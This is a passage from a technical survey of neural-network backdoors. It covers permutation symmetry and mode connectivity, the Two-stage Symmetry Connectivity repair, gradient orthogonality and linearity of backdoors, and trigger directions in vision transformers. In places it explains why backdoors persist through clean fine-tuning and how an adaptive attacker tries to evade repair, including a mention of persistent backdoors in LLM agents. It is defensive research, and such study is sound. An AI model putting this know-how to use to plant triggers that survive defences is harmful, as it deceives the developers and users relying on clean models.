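so the next layer undoes each reordering as it reads its inputs. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{35160}$ such reorderings for VGG-16. Every trained network has that many functionally identical copies, and which one a training run reaches depends only on the random seed.

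### One basin after reordering

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that arbitrary neuron order causes the high barriers on straight lines between independently trained networks. Informally, they proposed that most networks found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual training method) belong to a set whose members' neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two networks. The formal version applies only to networks above some unspecified width (the number of neurons per layer).

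They proved a version for untrained, randomly initialized networks with one hidden layer. With $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden neurons, some reordering brings the output of the interpolated network within about $h^{-1/(2d+4)}$ of the interpolation of the two original networks' outputs. This bound shrinks so slowly with width that halving it for MNIST, where $d$ is 784, would take a network about $2^{1572}$ times as wide.

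Most of their support is experimental and indirect. They trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between independently trained networks with those between randomly reordered copies of a single network. The barriers were strikingly similar across widths, depths and data sets, as we would expect if neuron order were the main difference between training runs. However, similar barriers don't prove that a suitable reordering exists. On VGG and ResNet, their search found no reordering that lowered the barrier between independently trained networks. But it also failed on the reordered copies, where a reordering that removes the barrier certainly existed, so its failure on independently trained networks is only weak evidence against the conjecture.

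Ainsworth and colleagues made the search practical with three methods:

- Activation matching runs the same pictures through both networks and pairs neurons that respond similarly. Each layer is a standard assignment problem with a fast exact solution.
- Weight matching uses no pictures and looks for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together. The exact problem is NP-hard, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, usually within seconds or minutes.
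- The straight-through method starts from weight matching and then searches for the reordering that gives the network halfway between the two the lowest loss. It works best and takes much longer.

All three methods eliminated the barrier on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching eliminated it between sufficiently wide ResNets but not between those of ordinary width. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67% but did not disappear.

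Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two networks that no reordering can connect without a barrier. Their example doesn't refute the conjecture, because SGD did not produce the networks, but it shows that the single basin depends on training and isn't a property of the architecture. The conjecture is nearly impossible to refute for realistic networks, because they have too many reorderings to check.

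### The conjecture in 2025 and 2026

*Model Merging* (2026) still presents the common basin as a hypothesis. Recent theory covers simpler cases. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate a teacher network. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in a class of linear networks, any two zero-loss solutions are connected after a suitable reordering of neurons. The sign of a determinant can divide these solutions into separate pieces, and swapping two neurons flips that sign. But the connecting path may be curved, so the theorem doesn't show that the solutions lie in one basin.

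Other papers study newer architectures. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that straight-line connectivity typically fails between networks as trained but often appears once researchers account for symmetries, which in some architectures include more than reorderings. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) tests straight-line connectivity on image and language Transformers, including a 12-layer GPT-2, reordering their attention heads. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many subnetworks, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) shows that shifting the routing scores leaves the barrier unchanged, so only the order of the experts matters.

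*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates a weak form of the conjecture from a strong one. In the weak form, the reordering of network A may depend on which network B we compare it with, while in the strong form each network has a single reordering that works with all the others. Our definition of a basin requires the strong form, because every pair in the set has to be joined at once. Most experiments align only two networks at a time, so they support only the weak form.

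None of this directly establishes whether clean and backdoored networks share a basin, because the conjecture concerns networks trained on the same data. Applied to a poisoned training set, it predicts that two wide backdoored networks from different starting weights can be aligned so that both clean loss and backdoor loss stay low between them. Its claim about "most SGD solutions" doesn't cover a clean network paired with a backdoored one, because SGD on clean data would almost never produce a network that responds to the attacker's trigger.

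Alignment can still work when two networks are trained on different data sets. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 so that one network saw mostly the first 50 classes and the other mostly the last 50. After weight matching, a merged network had lower test loss than either, though not higher accuracy. Unlike clean and poisoned data, however, those two data sets never had conflicting labels for the same kind of picture.

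### The same backdoor in many places

A reordered copy of a backdoored network gives the same output as the original on every input, so it has the same clean accuracy and ASR. But a high barrier can still separate the two networks, in clean loss as well as backdoor loss. A barrier between two networks is therefore not evidence that only one of them has a backdoor, or even that they behave differently.

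Clean networks have just as many reordered copies as backdoored ones, spread through weight space in the same way. Raw coordinates alone can't separate the two kinds, because a large change in coordinates may mean no change in behaviour. Comparisons are safer when the networks share a training history. The purified models in Min and colleagues' experiments began as copies of the backdoored network, so their neurons were probably still in much the same order, and the lines between them and that network mostly reflect what the repair changed.

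### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

Peng and colleagues turned the barrier between reordered copies into a repair method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity. The plain curve repair that they had re-tested ended at a fine-tuned copy. The new method uses a reordered copy instead, which the defender can make without knowing the trigger. Each round goes as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored network and reorder each hidden layer so that its features differ as much as possible from the original's on clean pictures.
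2. Train a quadratic Bezier curve between the original and the copy on clean pictures, and take the network at $t=0.4$.
3. Reorder that network to match the original as closely as possible.
4. Train a second curve on clean pictures, from the original to the realigned network, and again take the network at $t=0.4$.
5. Fine-tune the result slightly and use it as the starting network for the next round.

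For image classifiers they run three rounds, because one is often not enough. If $z_i$ lists the outputs of a layer's neurons on clean picture $i$, step 1 looks for the reordering $P$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \|z_i - P z_i\|^2 = 2\sum_i \|z_i\|^2 - 2\sum_i z_i\cdot P z_i.$$

Reordering doesn't change the length of $z_i$, so the first term on the right is fixed. Maximising the distance thus means pairing each neuron with one that tends not to fire at the same time. This is activation matching in reverse, and the same algorithm solves it. In the two-neuron network, step 1 would choose the swap.

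Both losses rise on the first curve because the reordering mismatches neurons throughout the network. On the initial straight line, each neuron's weights at $t=0.4$ are a mix of 60% of one neuron's weights and 40% of those of another neuron with a different function. This disrupts both the response to the trigger and the recognition of ordinary objects. Training then repairs only the clean response, as on any clean-trained curve. Clean loss recovers only partly because a single set of adjustable weights, trained on few pictures, has to repair every network along the curve.

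Steps 3 and 4 are meant to recover clean accuracy. Realignment puts neurons with similar clean responses back in the same positions, so the second curve no longer averages unrelated features. Clean loss is lower along this curve than at the network taken from the first curve. Backdoor loss rises gradually from the backdoored end, because the other end has largely lost its response to the trigger. The backdoored network still contributes much of the point at $t=0.4$, which helps explain why the method needs several rounds.

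### Results and the cost in accuracy

The defender again had 5% of the clean training data. The table shows clean accuracy and ASR (both in per cent) before and after three rounds, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate and ResNet-50 on ImageNet100 at 1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | ImageNet100 accuracy | ImageNet100 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.64 → 89.19 | 88.74 → 1.90 | 84.56 → 78.06 | 99.86 → 0.14 |
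| Blended | 93.66 → 90.14 | 99.61 → 10.53 | 84.90 → 75.88 | 98.04 → 6.35 |
| SSBA | 93.27 → 89.43 | 94.91 → 2.18 | 84.02 → 79.88 | 99.43 → 4.91 |
| LF | 93.36 → 88.50 | 98.03 → 3.78 | 83.92 → 78.58 | 99.56 → 5.41 |
| WaNet | 91.76 → 90.46 | 85.50 → 1.34 | 79.62 → 80.20 | 90.69 → 0.32 |
| SIG | 93.29 → 90.39 | 95.06 → 2.19 | 84.16 → 80.22 | 70.08 → 9.98 |
| Input-aware | 91.51 → 90.40 | 90.20 → 5.07 | 77.66 → 76.46 | 65.13 → 1.09 |

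Every attack they tested on these data sets ended below 15%, their threshold for a successful defence. Accuracy usually fell more on ImageNet100, where the network attacked with Blended lost 9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 on CIFAR-10. Networks that had never been poisoned lost less, with drops of 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet100.

Repair can reduce accuracy much more in image encoders. In a backdoored CLIP model, it cut the ASR from 99.39% to 1.28%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10, tested without further training, fell from 69.95% to 41.59%. Peng and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the repair pictures, which came from a captioned photo collection, were too unlike CIFAR-10.

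They also tested an attacker who anticipates the repair. This attacker makes a reordered copy of the network and trains a curve of backdoored networks between the original and the copy, updating both ends. On CIFAR-10, the repair still reduced ASR to 7.26% or less for all eight attacks. One possible reason is that the defender's reordering differed from the attacker's, since many reorderings can reach the maximum in step 1.

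These results support the idea that a barrier in clean loss along the starting line helps a clean-trained curve lose the backdoor. But the overall comparison is uneven, because three rounds of two curves take 1,200 passes over the clean data, while the single plain curve takes 200. The first curve alone provides better evidence, since ASR fell faster along it than along the plain curve. Clean accuracy also fell faster, so some of the drop in ASR may reflect general damage.

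It is also unclear how far the repaired networks are from a working backdoor. Peng and colleagues did not report a retuning test like Min and colleagues' for their method, and the 10.53% left after Blended suggests that some response to the trigger remains.

### Theorems about upper bounds

Peng and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why reordering raises the loss. Take three well-trained networks $A$, $B$ and $C$ of the same design, and let $M_\ell(A,B;D)$ be the total squared distance between the layer-$\ell$ features of $A$ and $B$ on a data set $D$. Theorem 4.2 assumes that the activation and loss functions are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs. It has three further conditions:

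1. $M_\ell(A,B;D) \le M_\ell(A,C;D)$ in every layer, so $B$'s features are at least as close to $A$'s as $C$'s are.
2. $B$ and $C$ have weights of the same overall size in each layer.
3. The curves from $A$ to $B$ and from $A$ to $C$ bend by the same amount in each layer.

The conclusion is that the average losses along the two curves have upper bounds $U_{A,B}$ and $U_{A,C}$ with $U_{A,B} \le U_{A,C}$.

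The proof tracks how far features can drift along a curve. If $\delta_1$ is the bend in the first layer's weights and $x_0$ is the input, the first-layer features at position $t$ satisfy

$$\|z^{(t)} - z^{A}\| \;\le\; t\,\|z^{B}-z^{A}\| + 2t(1-t)\,\|\delta_1\|\,\|x_0\|.$$

Later layers can magnify this drift only by limited factors, which bounds the final loss. The bound grows with the distance between the endpoint networks' features.

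Corollary 4.3 applies this to reorderings of one network. Let $\hat B$ be the version of $B$ that best matches $A$ and $B'$ the version that matches it worst. Then

$$U_{A,\hat B} \;\le\; U_{A,B} \;\le\; U_{A,B'}.$$

Condition 2 holds because reordering doesn't change the size of the weights. Condition 3 is still an assumption, and it is hard to justify in the case that matters here. A curve from a network to a badly matched copy has to bend to keep clean loss low, while no bend is needed if the copy is identical.

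More importantly, the results order upper bounds on the losses, not the losses themselves. One curve could have a bound of 5 and a loss of 4 while another has a bound of 8 and a loss of 1. For any two finite losses, we can find upper bounds in either order, so the theorem's content depends entirely on the particular bounds its proof constructs. Peng and colleagues do not show that those bounds are close to the actual losses.

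The bounds also treat clean and triggered pictures alike. Reordering raises the loss on both, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge for clean pictures. In practice, the two losses differ because the curve is trained only on clean pictures. The theorem does not model training, so it can't guarantee that the attack fails anywhere on the first curve or stays defeated on the second, and the case for the method rests on the measured ASR.

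### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have aligned an independently trained clean network with a backdoored one and measured ASR along the straight line between them. Peng and colleagues aligned only networks derived from the same backdoored one. Lubana and colleagues came closest with their cue experiments. A barrier remained after they matched activations, but a trigger may behave differently from a cue.

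The experiment would need wide networks, because at ordinary widths even two clean networks can have a loss barrier between them after alignment. For comparison, it would also need aligned pairs of clean networks and aligned pairs of networks with the same backdoor. If clean loss stayed as flat between a clean and a backdoored network as between two clean ones, clean and backdoored networks would share a clean-loss basin, up to neuron reordering, even without a shared training history. ASR would still have to fall somewhere on the line from the backdoored network to the clean one, and researchers could compare where it falls for different attacks.

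The choice of pictures for the alignment would matter too. The trigger neuron in our two-neuron example is inactive on every clean picture. If a real network has many such neurons, matching activations on clean pictures can't determine how to pair them. The network halfway along the line between two networks with the same backdoor might then lack the backdoor only because their trigger neurons were mismatched. Repeating the alignment with triggered pictures included would show whether that had happened.

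## Are clean and trigger gradients perpendicular, and is the trigger response linear?

The two-weight model has a separate trigger weight, which training on clean pictures can't change. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) propose a looser version of this idea for whole networks. They argue that the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss are close to perpendicular, and that the neurons carrying the backdoor respond almost linearly. They use these two properties to explain why 12 defences work against some of 14 attacks and fail against others.

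### The backdoor first, the clean task afterwards

The argument starts from how fast networks learn a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. After 10 passes, the BadNets network had an ASR of 100% but a clean accuracy of only 71%, which rose to 94% after 100 passes. For all 13 attacks they measured in this way, ASR was at least 93% after 10 passes.

They therefore treat poisoned training as two tasks in sequence, first the backdoor and then the clean task. Research on networks that learn tasks in sequence is called continual learning, and its central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier task while learning a later one. In these terms, a backdoor that survives clean training is a task the network hasn't forgotten.

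The two stages overlap a good deal. A network with 71% accuracy has already learned much of the clean task, and ordinary poisoned training includes triggered pictures until the end, so the network has no chance to forget them. To test forgetting directly, the team trained a BadNets network on poisoned data for 10 passes and then on clean data alone for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and ASR stayed at 100%.

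The backdoor's persistence is surprising because the network still had a lot to learn from clean pictures. It also conflicts with fine-tuning experiments by Wei, Liu and Zha and by Zhao and colleagues, which weakened or removed patch backdoors. The two-stage test used one attack and one training schedule, so it shows that a BadNets backdoor can survive long clean training but doesn't establish that this is typical.

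### Why perpendicular updates preserve the backdoor

Let $W_b$ be the weights at the end of the backdoor stage and $W_c$ the weights at the end of the clean stage. Near $W_b$, we can approximate the network by a linear function of its weights:

$$f(x, W_c) \approx f(x, W_b) + \nabla f(x, W_b)\cdot (W_c - W_b).$$

$\nabla f$ is the gradient of the network's output, which lists how much the output changes with each weight. If the gradient for a triggered picture $x_b$ is perpendicular to the total weight change $W_c - W_b$, the last term is zero and $f(x_b, W_c) = f(x_b, W_b)$. This result is Theorem 3.4 in Zhang and colleagues' paper, and the argument above is its whole proof.

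The theorem's conclusion depends entirely on this assumption. In a linearized network, a weight change is perpendicular to the output gradient for a picture exactly when it leaves the output on that picture unchanged. The theorem applies to orthogonal gradient descent, a continual-learning method that removes from each update the part that would change earlier outputs. Ordinary training doesn't remove that part, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor has no triggered pictures to compute it from.

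Some linear models meet the condition exactly. When clean data have no extent in the trigger's direction, as in one of the theorems by Peinemann and colleagues, every clean gradient is perpendicular to the trigger's. Deep networks would have to be wide enough for the linear approximation to hold. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested this approximation by training increasingly wide networks on sequences of tasks. The relative change in the weights remained large even at widths beyond those used in practice, so the linear account of forgetting did not apply. The approximation is also unlikely to hold for a ResNet-18 that gains 18 points of clean accuracy in its second stage.

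### A bound for ordinary training

For updates that aren't perpendicular, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how much clean training can harm the backdoor. Let $r_b$ be the average squared error on triggered pictures, measured against the attacker's label, after the backdoor stage. Let $\tilde r_b$ be the same error after the clean stage, and let $\Delta(x_b)$ be the change that clean training causes in the output on $x_b$. Theorem 3.6 is

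$$\tilde r_b \;\le\; 2\,r_b + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x_b)^2\big].$$

The bound follows from the inequality $(p+q)^2 \le 2p^2+2q^2$, with $p$ as the old error and $q$ as the change. Suppose the output on every triggered picture is 0.1 away from the attacker's label, and clean training moves it by 0.2. The bound is then $0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10$. If the output moves away from the label, the true squared error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, close to the bound. If it moves toward the label, it overshoots by 0.1, and the squared error is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, the same as before.

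The bound can therefore show that a backdoor survives, but not that clean training removes it. Zhang and colleagues interpret a large second term as a sign of removal, which doesn't follow from an upper limit on the error.

Lemma 3.7 connects the second term to gradients. Let the columns of $\Phi_c$ be the output gradients for the clean pictures, and those of $\Phi_b$ the output gradients for $n_b$ triggered pictures. Let $Y$ list the errors on clean pictures that the clean stage has to correct. Then

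$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x_b)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n_b}\,\big\|(\Phi_c^{\top}\Phi_c)^{-1}\big\|^2\;\|Y\|^2\;\big\|\Phi_c^{\top}\Phi_b\big\|_F^2 .$$

The last factor is the sum of the squared dot products between every clean gradient and every triggered one, so it is small when the two sets of gradients are nearly perpendicular.

The proof assumes that $\Phi_c$ is invertible and therefore square, which would require exactly as many clean pictures as weights. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. The assumption also rules out the case the lemma is supposed to explain, because the columns of an invertible matrix span the whole weight space and only a zero gradient is perpendicular to all of them.

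Fortunately, the bound doesn't need this assumption. If there are more weights than pictures, gradient descent on the linearized network moves the weights only along combinations of clean gradients. As long as those gradients are linearly independent, it ends at

$$W_c = W_b + \Phi_c(\Phi_c^{\top}\Phi_c)^{-1}Y.$$

Multiplying the weight change by $\Phi_b^{\top}$ gives the change in output on the triggered pictures, and the same inequality follows. This version also shows more clearly that, for the backdoor to persist, the gradient for each clean picture must be nearly perpendicular to the gradient for each triggered one.

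### What the angle measures

The orthogonality score uses averages instead. Zhang and colleagues take a batch of 1,024 clean pictures and one of triggered pictures, average the loss gradient over each batch to get $g_c$ and $g_b$, and compute the angle between them:

$$\alpha = \arccos\frac{g_c\cdot g_b}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_b\|}.$$

The average clean gradient can be perpendicular to the trigger's gradient even when the individual clean gradients aren't. Suppose two clean pictures have gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the trigger's gradient is $(0,1)$. The clean average is $(1,0)$, which is perpendicular to the trigger's gradient. But if the network makes an error on the first picture and none on the second, correcting the error without changing the output on the second picture moves the weights along $(1,1)$, which changes the trigger response.

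At the end of training, the angle between the clean and trigger gradients was 78.79° for BadNets, 65.44° for WaNet and 42.95° for the composite trigger. For a clean network, it was 42.27°. Zhang and colleagues count about 70° as perpendicular for deep networks, but the cosine of 70° is 0.34, so a small step along the clean gradient changes the backdoor loss 34% as much as a step of the same length along the backdoor's own gradient. Two random vectors with 11 million entries would almost always be within a tenth of a degree of 90°, so gradients at 70° are far more aligned than they would be by chance.

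Zhang and colleagues cite *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) for the 70° threshold. That paper reports a trend in which the angles between tasks' gradients move closer to 90° as networks get wider. It measures each task's gradient at the weights where training on that task ended, whereas the backdoor score compares two gradients at the same weights.

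The clean network's 42.27° is a more useful reference point than 90°. Compared with that, most triggers produce gradients that have unusually little in common with clean ones. The composite trigger's angle is about the same as the clean network's, as we might expect since the trigger is built from ordinary objects.

However, the angle also changes with the network's depth and activation function, even for the same attack. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it was 59.71° in a network with four convolutional layers, 68.53° with six and 76.19° with eight, although ASR was at least 99% in all three. Replacing ReLU in ResNet-18 with Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, lowered the angle to 47.07° with ASR still at 100%. The Softplus network had learned the backdoor when its clean accuracy was only 22%. It therefore showed the two stages more clearly than the ReLU network, even though its angle was much smaller.

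Two of Zhang and colleagues' experiments appear to use the same setup, a plain warping trigger on 10% of the training images, but one gave an angle of 59.79° and the other 73.76°. A difference of a few degrees between two attacks therefore means little.

When the angle between the clean gradient $g_c$ and the backdoor gradient $g_b$ is below 90°, a small clean training step lowers the backdoor loss. This follows from a result that Mirzadeh and colleagues show for any two tasks: a small step of size $\eta$ on one changes the loss on the other by about $-\eta\, g_b\cdot g_c$, which is zero at 90° and negative at smaller angles. It also requires that $g_b$ be computed with the attacker's labels, as the theory's definition of the backdoor task implies. All 13 attacks had angles below 90°, so to first order, clean training should slightly strengthen every one of these backdoors. Consistent with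 this, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that backdoors in language-model agents tended to survive clean fine-tuning better when their gradients were more compatible with those of the clean task.

The score also depends partly on where training stops. At an exact minimum of the loss on a poisoned training set, the weighted clean and backdoor gradients cancel, so unless both are zero, the angle between them is 180°. Weight decay, early stopping or using new pictures can each make the angle smaller.

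### Which backdoors survive repair

Zhang and colleagues predict that pruning and unlearning work best against backdoors with large angles. Their own measurements on CIFAR-10 can be used to test this. The table below includes three attacks not described earlier. Lira uses a trained network to generate faint noise as its trigger, Instagram applies a photo filter, and Reflection adds what looks like a reflection in glass.

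It also includes two new repair methods. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the network on clean pictures while training it to match the attention patterns of a fine-tuned teacher network. These patterns show where in a picture a network's features are strongest. SEAM erases both tasks by training the network on random labels, then restores the clean task by training it on correct ones. All the attacks had an ASR of at least 94% before repair.

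| Attack | Angle | Linearity | ASR after fine-pruning, % | ASR after NAD, % | ASR after SEAM, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.79° | 0.99 | 1.51 | 0.87 | 1.45 |
| Lira | 72.78° | 1.00 | 60.37 | 100.00 | 2.01 |
| Blended | 72.63° | 1.00 | 5.93 | 2.22 | 2.03 |
| SIG | 72.16° | 0.77 | 79.08 | 96.47 | 0.07 |
| WaNet | 65.44° | 0.82 | 1.86 | 1.31 | 1.97 |
| Instagram | 62.41° | 0.82 | 0.58 | 2.13 | 2.34 |
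| Reflection | 61.03° | 0.88 | 99.87 | 99.01 | 27.02 |
| Composite | 42.95° | 0.68 | 91.27 | 93.89 | 52.35 |

Reflection and the composite trigger, which have the smallest angles, support the prediction. But SIG and Lira count as orthogonal by the 70° rule and still survive both fine-pruning and NAD, while WaNet and Instagram have smaller angles and nearly vanish. Four of the 13 attacks keep an ASR above 60% after both methods. They are two of the seven attacks above 70° and two of the six below, so the threshold barely helps predict which backdoors survive.

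The linearity score does somewhat better. Only one of the seven attacks with a score above 0.9 survives both methods, compared with three of the six attacks below it. With so few attacks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Whether an attack survives repair also varies between experiments. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs, fine-pruning and NAD each cut Lira's ASR below 1% but left Instagram's at 78% and 71%. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) also applied NAD to SIG on CIFAR-10, and ASR fell from 99.08% to 1.42%. Clean accuracy fell by 6 points in that experiment but by only 0.2 in Zhang and colleagues', which suggests that Wang, Ding and colleagues ran NAD more aggressively. SIG's survival in the table may therefore be due more to NAD's settings than to the attack.

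Experiments that keep the trigger fixed offer better support for a link between angle and removal. Zhang and colleagues lowered a network's confidence in the attacker's label by smoothing that label during training. For a patch trigger, the angle fell from 78.62° to 66.42° at the lowest setting, and ASR after NAD rose from 1.81% to 17.81%. In another experiment, the patch worked only on images from one chosen class. Angles dropped to about 50°, and ASR after NAD was between 12% and 43%.

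Still, the results don't fit a simple relation between the angle and the difficulty of removal. At an intermediate confidence, the angle had changed by less than one degree, but ASR after NAD had already risen to 8.74%. Among the three single-class patch networks, fine-pruning reduced ASR to 9.10% in the one with the smallest angle, 46.87°, but only to 50.12% in another at 49.36°. Changing the labels may affect both the angle and the difficulty of removal without either causing the other.

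### Persistent and easy to remove

Zhang and colleagues' theorems imply that a perpendicular backdoor survives clean training, but their hypotheses about defences imply that it is easy to remove. These implications are compatible for pruning. If a backdoor has its own neurons, clean gradients don't change them, and a defender who finds them can delete them without reducing clean accuracy.

SEAM is also compatible with both. Training on random labels can damage the whole network, including the trigger response. The clean training that follows restores only what helps on clean pictures, so it should not restore a perpendicular backdoor. This would explain why SEAM removed the SIG and Lira backdoors. Peng and colleagues' repair with reordered copies used the same principle.

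NAD is harder to reconcile with the theorems because it trains only on clean pictures. SIG and Lira survive it, as perpendicular backdoors should. BadNets has the largest angle, but NAD reduces its ASR to 0.87%. In the two-stage experiment, a BadNets backdoor in the same architecture survived 100 passes of clean training with an angle of 72.55° at the end, so the angle can't explain both outcomes.

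A likely reason is that the theory covers only small weight changes. Large steps can take a network to weights where the gradients are different, and such steps may weaken the trigger response even if the first small step would have strengthened it. To test this, researchers could fine-tune the same backdoored networks on clean pictures at several learning rates, recording the angle, the distance moved and the ASR throughout. If ASR depended on distance at every starting angle, the initial angle would matter less than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

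### Gradients, weight changes and activations

The word "orthogonal" can refer to gradients, to weight changes or to activations, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

Theorem 3.4 requires the total weight change from $W_b$ to $W_c$ to be perpendicular to the trigger's output gradient, but the score measures the angle between the gradients of two losses at one set of weights. The gradients change direction over thousands of training steps, so training that starts perpendicular to the trigger gradient may still end with a large component along it.

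The angle can also mislead in the opposite direction, as in the two-weight model, where the gradients were 45° apart even though clean training never changed the trigger weight. Weight disentanglement is a stronger condition than any of these because it requires that adding one task's weight change alter outputs only on that task's inputs.

Separate activations mean that the network represents the trigger and the picture's content in different neurons, or along different directions of a layer's activations. The two signals may still share weights further on. Consider the network

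$$f(x,s) = a\,(b\,x + c\,s), \qquad a = b = 1,\; c = 1.6.$$

Here $x$ is the content, $s$ is the trigger, and the signals $bx$ and $cs$ stay separate until both pass through the weight $a$. The output gradient with respect to $(a,b,c)$ is $(1,1,0)$ for a clean picture with $x=1$ and $(1.6,\,0,\,1)$ for the trigger alone. The angle between these gradients is 53°, even though the signals are separate before they reach $a$. If clean training raises $a$ to 1.5, the trigger's contribution rises from 1.6 to 2.4.

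Mirzadeh and colleagues make a similar point with linear networks. They construct two tasks for which a one-layer network forgets nothing of the first while learning the second. A two-layer network with no nonlinearity between its layers can compute exactly the same functions, but it may forget part of the first task because the tasks share weights. The effect of clean training on a backdoor therefore depends on how the network computes its function, as well as on the function itself.

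### The linearity score

Zhang and colleagues also use a linearity score, which they compute in three steps:

1. Rank the neurons in each layer by how much they contribute on triggered pictures, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, and keep the top 3%.
2. Add random Gaussian noise to the inputs of this smaller network.
3. At each layer, fit a linear regression that predicts the change in output from the change in input, and record $R^2$, the share of the variation that the fit explains.

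An $R^2$ of 1 means a linear relation predicts the changes perfectly. At the end of training, $R^2$ was 0.99 for BadNets, 0.82 for WaNet and 0.68 for the composite trigger, compared with 0.47 for a clean network.

If the trigger pushes a ReLU neuron's input far above zero, moderate noise can't bring it back below zero, so the neuron's output stays linear in its input. High scores therefore suggest that the trigger keeps the selected neurons' inputs well above zero across many images. Tanhshrink and Softplus are curved, but both are nearly linear at large positive inputs, and BadNets networks that used them scored 0.98 and 0.99.

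This is linearity in a narrow sense. For any single picture, small enough noise leaves almost every ReLU neuron on or off as before, so the response is exactly linear whether or not the network has a backdoor. The score depends on the amount of noise, and it doesn't show whether the attack grows in proportion to the trigger's strength, because a weaker trigger might not switch the neurons on at all. Choosing the most active neurons also favours high scores, but this can't fully explain them, since the composite trigger scored lower under the same procedure.

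From these measurements, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flat surface, or hyperplane, captures the backdoor and persists through clean training. Their proof relies on the measured scores and on the claim that clean training doesn't interfere with the backdoor's neurons, so it is better read as an interpretation of the experiments than as a separate mathematical result.

### A flat region in the space of pictures

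Wang, Ding and colleagues had earlier used "hyperplane" for something else, a set of input pictures. They consider triggers that overwrite fixed pixels. Let $m$ be 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, and let $t$ hold the trigger's pixel values. A triggered picture is

$$B(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Whatever the original picture, the result has the value $t$ at every covered pixel. The possible triggered pictures are therefore exactly those satisfying $Ax = At$, where $A$ is the diagonal matrix with $m$ on its diagonal.

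A one-pixel trigger on an MNIST digit fixes one of 784 values, so the set of triggered images lies in a hyperplane of 783 dimensions. A 3-by-3 patch on a CIFAR-10 picture fixes 27 of 3,072 colour values, which leaves 3,045 dimensions. That set is also flat, but it is smaller than a hyperplane, which would have 3,071 dimensions.

According to Theorem 3.3 in their paper, this flat set is the only backdoor region if the attack is perfect, meaning that every triggered picture gets the target label and no other pattern acts as a trigger. The set is flat only because of how the attacker makes triggered pictures. The theorem would hold for any function that assigned labels this way, even a lookup table with no neurons, so we can't infer from it whether the network is linear inside.

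A real network can't satisfy the conditions exactly. Its scores change continuously, so if a triggered picture clearly gets the target label, a picture with a slightly different patch will too. Wang, Ding and colleagues recognise that real backdoors only approximate the ideal. They drew the regions for small networks trained on points in a plane, using a trigger that set the second coordinate to 0.6. The backdoor region formed a band around the line where that coordinate is 0.6, and the band came closer to the ideal as they raised the share of poisoned points from 7.5% to 15%.

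They also confined a backdoor to known neurons in a ResNet-18. The trigger pushed most of those neurons' inputs above zero, onto the linear part of ReLU. Images without the trigger did not do this, nor did triggered images in a clean network. This agrees with the later linearity scores.

Their training method, NONE, finds neurons that are nearly always on, discards the training pictures that activate them unusually strongly, and resets those neurons. Across the planted backdoors in their main comparison, average ASR fell from 93.34% to 1.91%. But the method also removes poisoned pictures (at least 99% of them for two attacks on CIFAR-10), so the network continues training on almost clean data. This makes the drop in ASR weaker evidence that linearity causes backdoors.

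NONE also has limits that bear on the linear account. With a 20-by-20 patch on a 32-by-32 picture, ASR stayed at 99.82% under NONE, even though the flat-region theorem applies to patches of any size. But NONE cut WaNet's ASR from 96.71% to 0.69%, although a warp doesn't overwrite fixed pixels and lies outside the theorem. NONE's success evidently doesn't depend on the triggered pictures forming a flat set.

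### A trigger direction in vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by changing a network's internal activations. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects information from the others, and the network uses the class token to make its prediction. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

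The researchers knew the trigger, so they could compare each picture with its triggered version. If $h(x)$ is the residual stream at some layer, the trigger direction is the average difference

$$r = \text{average of } \big[h(B(x)) - h(x)\big].$$

Any network that responds to the trigger at all, backdoored or not, will have such an average. To test whether the direction produces the attack, Karayalçin and colleagues intervened on it in 33 backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet.

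Adding $r$ to the activations of all tokens in clean pictures made the network choose the target label 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 67.6% when adding it only to the class token. Subtracting $r$ from the activations of triggered pictures was less effective, raising accuracy on those pictures from 2.1% to 53.8% with all tokens and to 21.3% with the class token alone.

They then removed the direction from the weights. With $\hat r$ as the trigger direction scaled to length 1, they replaced the weight matrix $W$ of the embedding layer, and of every layer that writes to the residual stream, by

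$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W.$$

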